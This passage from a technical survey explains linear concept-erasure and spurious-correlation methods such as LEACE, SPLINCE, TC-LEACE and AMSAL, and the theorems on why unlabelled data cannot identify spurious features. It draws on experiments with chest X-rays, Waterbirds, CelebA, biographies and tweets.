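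The theorem on refitting without regularisation extends this to any representation, because SPLINCE and LEACE delete the same subspace and so lead to the same predictions. He and colleagues confirmed this with chest X-ray embeddings, where the AUC of retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 between the two methods.

The theorem does not apply in two settings. One is refitting with a penalty on large weights, because a classifier can use an amplified direction with smaller weights. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters tested this on Bias in Bios by removing gender and classifying whether each biography was a professor's. SPLINCE had higher overall and worst-group accuracy than LEACE and SAL, and the gap widened as the correlation between profession and gender grew. They found the same pattern when the task was to classify comments as toxic and the removed concept was language.

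The other setting is a frozen final layer, which is usual with large language models. In one experiment, Llama models continued sentences about people in various professions. Each profession had a stereotype score (high for "plumber") and a factual gender score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). A regression estimated how much each score affected the odds of the model producing "he" rather than "she". In the original Llama 2 7B, a one-point increase in the factual score multiplied the odds by 15.7. This multiplier fell to 12.1 after LEACE but rose to 24.3 after SPLINCE, while both methods removed most of the effect of the stereotype score. In Llama 3 8B, the factual score's multiplier fell from 19.0 to 13.4 after SPLINCE and to 7.7 after LEACE.

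Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters acknowledge that they have no theory of when keeping the covariance helps. They also report that the method can distort the embeddings and sometimes fails in the middle layers of a model.

### Erasing within each task class

He and colleagues used the split of the cross-covariance to show that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose an eraser makes the total covariance with Z zero, but the average representation still differs between the task classes. If Y and Z are correlated, the between-class part of the covariance is not zero, so the within-class part has to cancel it. In the example, the surviving score Y − 0.9Z has a covariance with Z of 0.171 between classes and −0.171 within them, so a linear probe can still detect the background among waterbirds alone.

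An eraser can therefore remove the concept from the whole population or from each task class, but it can't do both and keep a linear task signal. SPLINCE keeps that signal by design, so it always leaves information about the concept within at least one class. Nonlinear erasers face a similar limit. If the representation is completely independent of Z but still contains information about Y, it must depend on Z within some class.

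Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) instead erases the concept within each task class. It computes Cov(X, Z | Y) separately for each value of Y and deletes the subspace these vectors span, using the same whitening as LEACE. With two task classes and a concept with two values, it deletes at most two directions. In the example, both vectors lie along (0, 1), so TC-LEACE deletes the concept axis, and a new classifier can reach 97.7% accuracy whether or not Y and Z agree. Applying the fitted eraser to new examples doesn't require their labels.

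He and colleagues tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the concept was whether the image showed a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. Tubes are a known shortcut for pneumothorax classifiers, but the stated concern here was privacy, since a tube reveals that the patient has been treated. The table gives AUCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

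| Measure | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a tube within a diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting a tube within a diagnosis, better of linear probe and neural network | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the loss that LEACE caused, with nearly the same leakage. After LEACE, the linear probe found a pneumothorax harder to detect in images with a tube than in those without, as the example predicts. Keeping the shortcut explains only part of TC-LEACE's advantage, because TC-LEACE also did better when He and colleagues left out every image with a tube (0.854 compared with 0.808). Before erasure, the pneumothorax score predicted tube status with an AUC of 0.909, higher than the 0.886 that the true diagnosis would achieve. TC-LEACE reduced the score's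 AUC to 0.835, so it no longer predicted tube status better than the diagnosis does.

A neural network could still detect the tubes after either eraser was applied. After LEACE, a neural network could also still detect a pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.897, so much of the task information that the linear probe could no longer use was still in the embeddings in nonlinear form.

On CelebA, the benefit was smaller. Across 85 pairs of attributes, TC-LEACE reduced the part of the loss in task performance that comes from comparing people with different values of the concept, but the reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Most of the pairs were only weakly correlated. In the most strongly correlated third, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of this loss. In the most weakly correlated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes up to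 two directions instead of one. Whether TC-LEACE is worth using therefore depends on the correlation. He and colleagues provide a formula that predicts how much LEACE will reduce task performance. On CelebA, the formula's average error was about 0.003 in AUC.

### The labels these remedies need

JSE, SPLINCE and TC-LEACE all need task labels as well as concept labels. TC-LEACE needs both on the same examples because it measures how X varies with Z within a class. The tests in JSE do too, because they average over the four combinations of task and concept label. The SPLINCE formula contains Cov(X, Z) and Cov(X, Y) separately, so in principle one could estimate them from two different sets of examples.

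The combinations that matter most are also the rarest. In the X-ray experiment, TC-LEACE had to estimate one of its directions in a 768-dimensional space from only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. This is probably why the linear probe detected tubes slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. On Waterbirds, the direction for waterbirds would depend on the 56 training images of waterbirds on land.

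Task labels, however, are normally available because they were needed to train the classifier, and they can partly correct a faulty substitute for Z. The earlier proxy copies Y on a random 30% of the examples and equals Z on the rest. Y is constant within a task class, so the copied values add nothing to the covariance with X. The within-class cross-covariance is then 0.7 times the one from the true labels, so TC-LEACE deletes the correct direction. This correction fails when the proxy's mistakes correlate with another feature in the representation, such as the writer's income or region. It also becomes less reliable as the correlation between Y and Z approaches 1, because the concept then hardly varies within a class.

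## Why unlabelled data cannot say which feature is spurious

Task labels can correct some mistakes in a substitute for Z, but they do not show which feature Z should be. In Waterbirds, the bird and the background both predict the label. People know to remove the background only because they know from outside the data that the task is to recognise birds.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose that every photograph has two binary features, A (the kind of bird) and B (the kind of background), and a label Y that equals 1 half the time. Each feature matches Y in 95% of cases, and A and B are independent once Y is known. The combinations then have these frequencies:

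| A | B | Share of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Matches Y | Matches Y | 90.25% |
| Matches Y | Differs from Y | 4.75% |
| Differs from Y | Matches Y | 4.75% |
| Differs from Y | Differs from Y | 0.25% |

Two processes could have produced this table. In the bird world, Y records the kind of bird, with 5% of the labels wrong, and someone then pastes each bird onto a background that matches its label 95% of the time. In the habitat world, Y records the background, with 5% of the labels wrong, and someone then pastes in a bird that matches the label 95% of the time. The spurious feature is B in the bird world and A in the habitat world.

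Swapping A and B leaves the table unchanged, so both worlds produce the same photographs with the same labels in the same proportions. A procedure that receives only X and Y therefore has no basis for choosing different erasers for the bird world and the habitat world. If it uses the same eraser in both, it can remove the spurious feature in only one of them and will remove the wrong feature in the other.

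Suppose that in new photographs the spurious feature is independent of the label, while the other feature still matches the label 95% of the time. If the procedure erases B, a classifier trained on what remains scores 95% in the bird world and 50% in the habitat world, an average of 72.5%. A classifier that keeps both features does no better on average. A and B agree on half of the new photographs, where it can be right at most 95% of the time. On the other half, its accuracy in one world equals its error rate in the other, so its accuracy there averages 50% over the two worlds. Its overall average is therefore at most 72.5%.

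More data would not help, because the frequencies in the table are exact. It also would not help if the network represented the background more strongly than the bird, because the same photographs give the same representations in both worlds. A feature's strength is evidence of which feature is spurious only if we already assume that spurious features are the strong ones.

### The general result with task labels

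Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that the problem remains even when one feature is more predictive than the other. They studied data pooled from several environments, such as different hospitals or years, without a record of each example's environment. They call the direct causes of Y invariant, because their relation to Y stays the same in every environment. Other features that predict Y are spurious, and their relation to Y may change between environments.

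In one example, one feature matches the label 75% of the time and another matches it 85% of the time. The weaker feature could be invariant, while the stronger one matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Or the stronger feature could be invariant, while the weaker one matches 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Pooling the two environments in equal parts gives the same joint distribution in both cases.

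The general theorem follows from the fact that any joint distribution can be generated in more than one order. For a single invariant feature Xᵥ and a spurious feature Xₛ,

P(Xᵥ, Xₛ, Y) = P(Xₛ) P(Y | Xₛ) P(Xᵥ | Y, Xₛ)

One can therefore draw the spurious feature Xₛ first, then the label Y from its distribution given Xₛ, and the original invariant feature Xᵥ last. In this process Xₛ causes Y and Xᵥ does not, but the data have the same distribution. With several invariant features, the proof swaps one of them for the spurious features in the same way.

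The theorem assumes that a causal process generated the data, that the representation keeps all the information in both the invariant and the spurious features, and that the learner sees only the pooled pairs of X and Y. It shows that no method can be guaranteed to find the invariant features under these conditions alone. A method can still succeed on a particular dataset if its inductive bias happens to suit that dataset.

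Lin and colleagues showed this with coloured images of handwritten digits. In one version of the data, the label came from the digit's shape and the colour was spurious. In the other, the roles were reversed. The match rates were the same as in the example above, so the pooled training data had the same joint distribution of shape, colour and label in both versions. In the test data, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

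| Method | Environment labels | Label from shape | Label from colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure (LfF) | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Ordinary training relied mostly on colour in both versions. EIIL infers environments from an ordinarily trained classifier's predictions, and the argument for it in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) concerns a classifier that predicts from the spurious feature alone. The trained classifier nearly did this when the label came from the shape. When the label came from the colour, EIIL treated colour as spurious, although it was the real task feature. Only IRM, which looks for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every environment, did well on both versions, and it was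 given the environment labels.

### Embeddings without task labels

A task label at least narrows the search to features that predict it. Without a label, nothing in the data distinguishes the feature that defines the task from any other. In the two-world example, the photographs alone would show that A and B agree 90.5% of the time. But they could also contain a third feature, such as the weather, and nothing in them identifies the bird as the feature to keep.

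The Swiss court summaries are a more realistic case, since their embeddings encode both language and legal subject. A search engine should find relevant cases in any language, so it needs the subject and would do better without the language. A system that assigns documents to translators needs the language and may not need the subject. Both would use the same embeddings, so an eraser that works well for one could ruin the other.

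The same problem affects methods that have some information about the concept but cannot match it to individual examples. *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2023) discusses the limits of its eraser when the task and the unwanted attribute are strongly entangled. In one experiment, an eraser meant to remove race removed sentiment instead.

### Separating the features

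Before anyone can choose which feature to erase, an unsupervised method has to separate the features from one another. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that even this is impossible in general. They assume that each observation comes from at least two hidden factors z₁, …, z_d, which are independent and have a probability density:

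p(z) = p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … × p(z_d)

They then show that for infinitely many one-to-one functions f, f(z) has the same distribution as z, even though every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

In the simplest case, two independent factors each have a standard normal distribution, with z₁ controlling the bird in a photograph and z₂ the background. Rotating them by 45° gives (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which are also independent standard normal variables, but changing either one changes both the bird and the background. A generator that starts from these new variables and first undoes the rotation produces exactly the same photographs. A representation that separates the factors of one generator must mix those of the other. The construction extends to other distributions by converting each factor to a normal variable, rotating, and converting back.

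The theorem shows that no method that sees only the observations can be guaranteed to separate the factors of every possible generator. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this is true even with infinite data. But the theorem does not apply directly to A and B, which are binary and correlated. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for correlated factors but did not prove it. They also acknowledged that real data may have structure that a suitable method could use.

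Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to separate the factors in a dataset without labels. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets, and the random seed and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models did separate the factors well, but the researchers could not identify them without the true labels. Anyone choosing the settings of an unsupervised eraser faces the same difficulty.

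Two theorems from 2026 show what kind of structure would be enough:

- Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, allow correlated factors. They assume that each factor changes the observation in a direction perpendicular to the effects of the others, and that every combination of factor values can occur. With a further technical condition on how these directions vary, the factors are recoverable except for their order and the scale on which each is measured.
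- Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, assumes that the factors follow a mixture of normal distributions and that the generator is linear within each of a finite number of regions. With conditions that exclude certain symmetries, the factors are recoverable up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). Such a map can still mix the bird with the background, unless the factors are also uncorrelated within each component of the mixture.

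Simon and colleagues tested their result on simulated data with three, six or nine factors. Models with the perpendicularity constraint often came close to recovering the factors, while models without it fitted the data equally well but consistently failed to recover them. These simulations don't establish whether a real network's features meet the conditions. Even if they do, the model recovers the factors in an unknown order and without names, so someone still has to decide which one is the background.

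### Information that breaks the tie

The impossibility results apply only when the learner has X, or X and Y, and makes no further assumptions. They do not establish how much a small amount of additional information could help.

Knowing how common the concept is could help identify it. If a survey shows that 30% of a forum's members are women, a feature that splits the members in half is probably not gender. But this clue gets weaker as the spurious correlation gets stronger, because the rates of two binary features can differ by at most the share of examples on which the features disagree. In the Waterbirds training set, the bird and the background disagree on about 5% of the images. About 23% show a waterbird and about 26% have a water background, so an estimate of how common water backgrounds are would have to be very accurate to distinguish the background from the bird.

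A second environment helps if the spurious correlation differs there. In the digit data with labels based on shape, shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Concluding that colour is spurious assumes that only spurious relations change. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the spurious relation is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the task features in its linear model. Two environments may also be too few. In a simulation in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two environments left two possible sets of invariant features, and a third environment ruled one out.

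Zhou and colleagues give a sufficient condition for an arbitrary spurious subspace, which requires at least one more environment than the subspace has dimensions. In a 768-dimensional representation with one task direction and 767 spurious ones, that would mean 768 environments. Fewer can be enough if the spurious variation is confined to a few directions. They also show, under an unproven but plausible hardness assumption, that in some cases the data determine the answer but no fast algorithm can find it.

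Even when environment labels are unavailable, a dataset may record the time, place or other circumstances of each example. Lin and colleagues use such variables to divide the data into environments. Their method requires that the variable contain no information about the label beyond what the task features provide, and that every spurious relation change with it. They tested it on CelebA, where the task was to detect smiling and the spurious feature was gender. Ordinary training was 47.6% accurate in the worst test environment. Their method gave no improvement with one other annotation, such as age or glasses, but reached 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM with the gender labels. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) warns that one cannot verify from the data alone whether a variable meets such requirements.

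Someone who knows the concept's name can also collect several imperfect labels for it, for instance from different language models. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows how the joint distribution of such labels can replace perfect labels in a statistical analysis. The labels may have different error rates, but their errors must be independent given the true label and the recorded covariates. Related text can also substitute for labels if it contains more about the concept than about the task. Shao and colleagues found that user profiles contained too little about participation on a forum about English. Erasure with the profiles left a bias gap of 6.5%, compared with 3.6% with the true labels.

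People can judge directly which features belong to the task, but their answers depend on what they are asked. In an early study for *Salient ImageNet* (2021), crowd workers had to mark a feature as spurious if removing it would not change the object's label. Some marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog is still recognisable without visible limbs. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asks an expert to keep or remove each concept for the whole task, so the expert cannot mark a concept as spurious for one class and relevant to another.

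### When the task feature fits perfectly

We can use the labels to tell which feature is spurious if the task feature always matches them and the spurious feature does not. Suppose A now matches Y in every photograph, while B still matches it in 95%. A classifier can then reach 100% accuracy on the training data if we erase B, but at most 95% if we erase A.

This difference comes entirely from the exceptions. A, B and Y agree in about 950 of 1,000 photographs, and these would be equally likely if B defined the task. In the other 50 or so, Y matches A but not B, which would be impossible if B determined the label without error. In the original example, A and B also conflicted in some photographs, but Y matched A in half of them and B in the other half, so the evidence cancelled out.

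A sample therefore needs to contain exceptions. If B matches the label 95% of the time, a sample of 60 photographs has about a 95% chance of including at least one exception. If B matches it 99.9% of the time, even 1,000 photographs have a 37% chance of containing none. *BiasEdit* (2026) tests training sets with no exceptions. Existing methods trained on these sets often did worse than random guessing on test images that broke the correlation. Including exceptions doesn't guarantee success, as the results of ordinary training on Waterbirds show.

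The feature that fits the labels perfectly must also be the task feature. Suppose a hospital uses recorded diagnoses as labels and prints each one on its scan, and 5% of the diagnoses are wrong. The printed text matches the label every time, but the visible disease matches it only 95% of the time. Choosing the feature with the better fit would keep the printed text and erase the feature that represents the disease.

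A perfect task feature can make a second environment less useful. Lin and colleagues note that a classifier with this feature makes no errors in any environment, whether or not it also has the spurious one. Their comparison between environments therefore gives no reason to reject the spurious feature.

Debiasing based on wrong assumptions can make a model worse. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) compares debiasing methods on UrbanCars, a dataset of car images, without specifying the spurious features. Most of the methods had lower worst-group accuracy than an ordinary linear classifier trained on the same representations.

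| Extra information | Assumption | A case where it is false |
|---|---|---|
| How common the concept is | The figure applies to this dataset, and the task feature has a different rate | Women answer a forum's survey more often than men, so the survey overstates their share |
| A second environment | Only spurious relations to the label change | A second hospital uses different criteria for the same diagnosis |
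| Time, place or other circumstances | They add nothing about the label once the task features are known | The task is to classify land cover, and the extra variable is the climate |
| Several imperfect labels | Their errors are independent once the true label and the covariates are known | Two language models misread the same dialect |
| Related text | It contains more about the concept than about the task | Profiles mention users' jobs, and the task is to predict the topics of their questions |
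| Human judgement | The judges and the designers define the task in the same way | Crowd workers mark a dog's limbs as spurious |
| A perfect fit to the task labels | Only the task feature fits perfectly | A hospital prints the recorded diagnosis on each scan |
| The model's errors | The model relies on the spurious feature | The digit labels come from colour, which the model learns most easily |

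## Erasing with unpaired labels or a few labelled examples

Shao and colleagues designed AMSAL (assignment-maximisation spectral attribute removal) for concept labels that nobody can match to examples, as with the forum and its member survey. AMSAL tentatively assigns a concept value to each representation, computes the cross-covariance under that assignment, and uses it to improve the assignment. It then passes the final assignment to SAL.

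### How AMSAL finds a matching

The inputs are n representations x₁, …, xₙ and m distinct concept values z₁, …, zₘ, each written as a vector. For gender recorded as male or female, m is 2. An unknown function π gives the number of the value that belongs to each representation. AMSAL looks for π together with two matrices U and V, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, that maximise

Σᵢ xᵢᵀ U Vᵀ z_π(i)

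U and V project the representations and the concept values into a shared space, and the sum is large when each representation points the same way there as its value. Maximising over all three at once is intractable, so AMSAL alternates between them:

1. Start with a random matching π.
2. In the maximisation step, keep π fixed and compute Ω = Σᵢ xᵢ z_π(i)ᵀ, which is n times the cross-covariance matrix for centred data. A singular value decomposition of Ω gives the best U and V.
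3. In the assignment step, keep U and V fixed and score every possible pair by the dot product of Uᵀxᵢ and Vᵀzⱼ. Set pᵢⱼ to 1 if representation i receives value j and to 0 otherwise, and choose these numbers to maximise the total score of the chosen pairs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, up to a hundred times.

Step 3 is an integer linear program with two constraints. Each representation must receive exactly one value, and the number of representations that receive value j must lie between a lower and an upper bound. Shao and colleagues set these bounds 20% to 30% below and above the numbers expected from the known proportions. They ran AMSAL from three random starts and kept the result with the highest objective. SAL then deleted as many directions as the rank of Ω, which was between two and six in their experiments. The final matching is an ordinary set of labels, so another eraser, such as INLP,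 can replace SAL.

### Why the true matching should score well

AMSAL relies on the idea that a strong covariance between representations and concept values is unlikely to be a coincidence in a large sample. If a random matching pairs each representation with another example's value, the products in Ω tend to cancel out, whereas they add up under the true matching. Shao and colleagues' proposition is that, with high probability, the singular values of Ω have a larger sum under the true matching than under a random one. Their proof assumes that some hidden variable links X and Z, and that both have mean zero for each value of that variable, which would make the true covariance zero as well. Presumably they meant mean zero overall, which is enough for the products of mismatched pairs to cancel.

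The proposition compares the true matching only with random ones, but AMSAL searches for the best matching. If the concept has two equally common values, coded as 1 and −1, the assignment step gives 1 to the representations furthest along the current direction and −1 to those furthest the other way. If we ignore the bounds, AMSAL therefore searches for the direction along which the representations lie furthest from the centre on average. The only information about gender it uses is the proportions.

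In the earlier example with X = (Y + noise, Z + noise), when Y and Z are independent and evenly split, a matching that follows the task scores as high as one that follows the concept. If the network represents the task more strongly, the matching that follows the task scores higher. This is the two-world problem again, and class proportions resolve it only if they differ between Y and Z.

### Results on biographies

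Shao and colleagues fitted the erasers to 30,000 biographies from Bias in Bios. They compared AMSAL with k-means, which groups vectors around a chosen number of centres and ignores the proportions. With BERT vectors, k-means matched gender correctly for 100% of the biographies and AMSAL for 85%. A version of AMSAL with true labels for 20% of the biographies reached 99%. K-means, the simplest method, presumably did best because gender already splits these vectors into two groups.

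The differences in accuracy between the matchings did not affect the erasure. With each of the three, SAL reduced the TPR gap from 0.20 to 0.18 and kept task accuracy at 0.79, as it did with the true labels. But this is a weak test of the matchings, because SAL reduced the gap only slightly even with the true labels.

Matching was harder with FastText vectors, which represent a text by combining vectors for its words. All three matchings were right for only about 55% of the biographies. SAL with the true labels reduced the gap from 0.20 to 0.12 and lowered accuracy by one point. AMSAL reduced the gap only to 0.17 and lowered accuracy by three points, which suggests that it deleted something other than gender.

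A list of gendered words worked much better. Shao and colleagues guessed each person's gender from the listed words in the biography, and SAL did as well with these guesses as with the true labels. The comparison favours the list, because the dataset's gender labels come from a similar list, and the guesses matched more than 96% of them. Still, someone who can name the concept may have a better substitute for labels than the concept's proportions.

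AMSAL did better in a test with two attributes, where the task was to predict sentiment on a scale from one to five. The test used about 3,000 tweets from 817 people whose age and gender were known from a survey. AMSAL increased the average error from 0.745 to 0.754, but reduced the unevenness of the errors between men and women from 0.011 to 0.002, and between three age groups from 0.031 to 0.026. SAL with the true labels gave 0.757, 0.003 and 0.029, so AMSAL did at least as well, although differences this small on so few tweets may be chance.

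### When the matching follows the task

Shao and colleagues also tested AMSAL on a case where they expected it to struggle. They reused the tweets by speakers of African American English and Standard American English, with race as the concept and sentiment as the task. In one version of the data, race and sentiment were both evenly split. In the other, race was still evenly split, but one sentiment made up 80% of the tweets. Performance on the second version should be measured by macro F1 rather than accuracy, because a classifier that always chose the common sentiment would be 80% accurate but have a macro F1 of only 0.444.

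| Eraser | Accuracy, even split | TPR gap, even split | Macro F1, 80% one sentiment | TPR gap, 80% one sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| SAL with true labels | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| SAL with k-means | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| AMSAL | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| AMSAL with 20% of labels | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.06 |

With even splits, AMSAL reduced accuracy on the task almost to chance and increased the racial gap. SAL deleted sentiment because all the matchings, including those from k-means, agreed with sentiment on 74% to 76% of the tweets but with race on only 55% to 59%.

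Unequal proportions should help because a matching along sentiment would put 80% of the tweets in one group, well outside the bounds for a 50% attribute. Shao and colleagues report that AMSAL could then distinguish race from sentiment quite consistently and that the gap fell. The scores support only a modest version of this claim. The gap fell from 0.06 to 0.04, but macro F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.49, not far above the score for always giving the same answer. Macro F1 was 0.65 when SAL used the true labels, so most of the drop came from the matching.

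They advise users to compare the matching with the task labels before erasing anything. If the two agree closely, erasure is likely to damage performance on the task. This check would have revealed the failure in the balanced experiment, and it requires no labels beyond the task labels, which are already available.

For a spurious feature, however, the check can reject a correct matching. A perfect matching of backgrounds in Waterbirds would agree with the bird labels on 95% of the training images, so it would fail. The check doesn't distinguish a matching that has mistakenly recovered the task labels from one that has correctly recovered a feature closely correlated with them. Running AMSAL separately within each task class would avoid the problem, since Y is constant there and the matching can't recover it instead of the concept. But this requires the concept's proportions within each class,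 which a survey of the whole forum doesn't provide.

### What a labelled seed adds

The version of AMSAL with 20% of the labels uses the labelled examples only to choose among the matchings from different starts and iterations, not to compute U, V or Ω. It keeps the matching that agrees best with these examples instead of the one with the highest objective value.

This is enough when a good matching is among the candidates. Shao and colleagues tested it on CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark that measures how often a language model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a nearly identical one without the stereotype. They used four language models and three kinds of bias (gender, race and religion), and in all twelve cases SAL gave the same score with a 20% seed as with all the labels. For gender bias in BERT, it reduced the preference for stereotypes from 57.3% to 51.5%, where 50% is neutral. AMSAL without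 labels reduced it to 54.2%. For religion, erasure increased the preference for stereotypes in all four models, even with all the labels.

Larger seeds gave more accurate matchings on the tweets with age and gender, but Shao and colleagues describe the differences as not very large. This fits the seed's limited role, which is to choose among several candidates. A small seed is often enough to identify the best one, and a larger seed can't improve the candidates themselves.

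It also explains why 20% of the labels were not enough for the balanced tweets. The candidates all followed sentiment, so even the one that agreed best with race was a poor match. INLP's result is harder to explain. Using the matching chosen with the seed, it kept accuracy at 0.75 and reduced the gap to 0.08, about as good as its 0.74 and 0.10 with all the labels.

The seed, 20% of the 30,000 tweets, contained 6,000 labels that would have been more useful as training data for the eraser. When Shao and colleagues fitted SAL directly to 5,000 labelled tweets, accuracy in the evenly split version stayed at 0.76 and the gap fell from 0.14 to 0.11, the same as with all the labels. With true labels, sentiment doesn't systematically bias the cross-covariance when race and sentiment are independent.

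### Spreading a few labels to the rest

A labelled seed can also be used to train a classifier for the concept, which then labels the remaining examples. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) first trains a network on the labelled examples to predict the spurious attribute. When the network is confident enough about an unlabelled example, it also trains on that example, using its own prediction as the label. The method then trains a new classifier for the task with Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group, using the predicted attributes to define the groups.

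Rare groups are a problem in the first stage because the network's confidence rises sooner on the common ones. In a test on CelebA, blond men made up 0.7% of the unlabelled images that passed a fixed confidence threshold. Nam and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each combination of task label and attribute, so that all four combinations supply about the same number of images. This raised the share of blond men to 29.5%, and the network's accuracy at recognising their gender rose from 67.8% to 75.7%.

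Their labels came from the validation set. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, for different fractions of that set, with JTT for comparison. JTT uses these labels only to choose its settings.

| Share of validation labels | Waterbirds, JTT | Waterbirds, spread labels | CelebA, JTT | CelebA, spread labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.7 | 89.0 | 81.1 | 89.8 |
| 20% | 84.0 | 88.9 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
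| 10% | 86.9 | 88.9 | 81.1 | 90.0 |
| 5% | 76.0 | 87.1 | 82.2 | 86.7 |

Group DRO with a true label on every image reached 89.2% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA, while ordinary training reached 72.6% and 47.2%. On CelebA, the 5% row nearly matched the fully labelled result using 993 labels instead of more than 180,000. On Waterbirds, the 10% row used only 58 labelled images to train the attribute classifier.

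The Waterbirds figure is optimistic, though, because those 58 images came from a balanced validation set and included six from the smallest group, waterbirds on land. A random 58 images from the training set would average fewer than one. The CelebA result is more convincing because the labelled images there had about the same share of blond men as the unlabelled ones. At 5%, the attribute classifier learned from only four images of blond men.

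*BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar two-stage method with 32 labelled training images from each group and as many again for validation. Its worst-group accuracy was 89.6% on Waterbirds and 83.8% on CelebA, compared with 90.9% and 89.3% for Group DRO with all the labels. JTT reached 88.0% and 77.8% in the same tests, so the labels added only 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 6 on CelebA. Collecting them would also take more work than labelling 32 images per group. Only one waterbird in twenty is on land, so an annotator would have to look at more than 600 waterbirds to find 32 that are.

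The spread labels from BARACK's first stage identified the group correctly for only 89.4% of CelebA images. Sohoni and colleagues prove that the extra loss on the worst group is at most proportional to r/q, plus a term that shrinks with more data, where r is the error rate of the spread labels and q is the smallest group's share of the data. For Waterbirds, r is about 8.5% and q is 1.2%, so r/q is about 7, which makes the bound too loose to explain the good results.

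A better explanation is that the mistakes were close to random. Sohoni and colleagues took the true labels, flipped some at random to match the error pattern of the spread labels, and ran Group DRO again. In most settings, worst-group accuracy was similar with both sets of labels. This is encouraging for linear erasure, where random label errors do no harm beyond adding sampling error. But the evidence is indirect, because both papers retrain the classifier instead of erasing a concept.

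An eraser might benefit less when the classifier that spreads the labels uses the same representations, because the classifier's mistakes then depend on them. Suppose that a concept has two equally common values, that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that a linear classifier trained on a small labelled seed has weights pointing 45° away from the true difference between the class averages. If the class averages are four standard deviations apart, the classifier labels 92% of new examples correctly, and with unlimited unlabelled data the cross-covariance computed from these labels points only 6° away from the true one. If the averages are one standard deviation apart, the classifier labels 64% correctly and the cross-covariance is 38° off, even with unlimited data. Spreading therefore corrects a poor estimate when the concept forms well-separated groups, but otherwise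 mostly reproduces the seed's error.

The classifier may also rely partly on task features, as concept probes often do. Sohoni and colleagues reduce this risk by giving their group classifier the task label, so it only has to distinguish land backgrounds from water backgrounds among birds of a known kind. When they left the task label out, worst-group accuracy fell on all four datasets they tested, often by ten points or more.

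*SpurCon* (2026), a method for medical images, obtains a similar benefit by choosing the seed carefully. Experts pick a few images for each value of the spurious attribute, spread evenly over the diagnoses. The method averages the embeddings in each set to form a prototype, then gives every other image the label of its nearest prototype, with no further training. Because each set has the same mix of diagnoses, the difference between the prototypes should contain little information about the diagnosis. An eraser could delete that difference directly, although an average of a few images is a noisy estimate in hundreds of dimensions.

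Spreading labels works best for features that are easy to recognise. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) also finds that very few labelled examples are enough to train an attribute classifier, and attributes this to spurious features being easier to learn than the task. This result may partly reflect the benchmarks used. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tests SpRAy, which finds groups from the image regions that influence a model's predictions. Its labels were much worse when the spurious feature was more complex or less distinct than a simple square. SpRAy uses no seed, so the comparison is indirect, but a subtle feature would presumably need a larger seed.

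### Borrowing labels from another language

Sometimes the labelled examples are in a different dataset. Most text with demographic labels is in English, for example, but a multilingual language model represents many languages in one space. If the model represents gender along similar directions in each language, an eraser fitted to English and German biographies might also work on French ones.

Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, test this with a method called IMSAE. It fits SAL to the labelled examples from all the source languages together, deletes the leading directions, and then repeats this on what remains for other subsets of the languages. With two source languages, there are three rounds, one for both languages together and one for each alone. For a concept with two values, a single pooled fit would delete only one direction,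 an average that may not exactly match the direction in any of the languages. IMSAE deletes the directions for several mixtures of languages, aiming to include one close to the direction in the unlabelled language. This assumes that the average representations in every language are combinations of a small set of shared vectors.

On biographies in English, German and French, labels from other languages helped only a little. Averaged across three language models and the three target languages, SAL fitted to the target language's labels reduced the TPR gap by 2.6 percentage points, while IMSAE fitted only to labels from other languages reduced it by 0.6.

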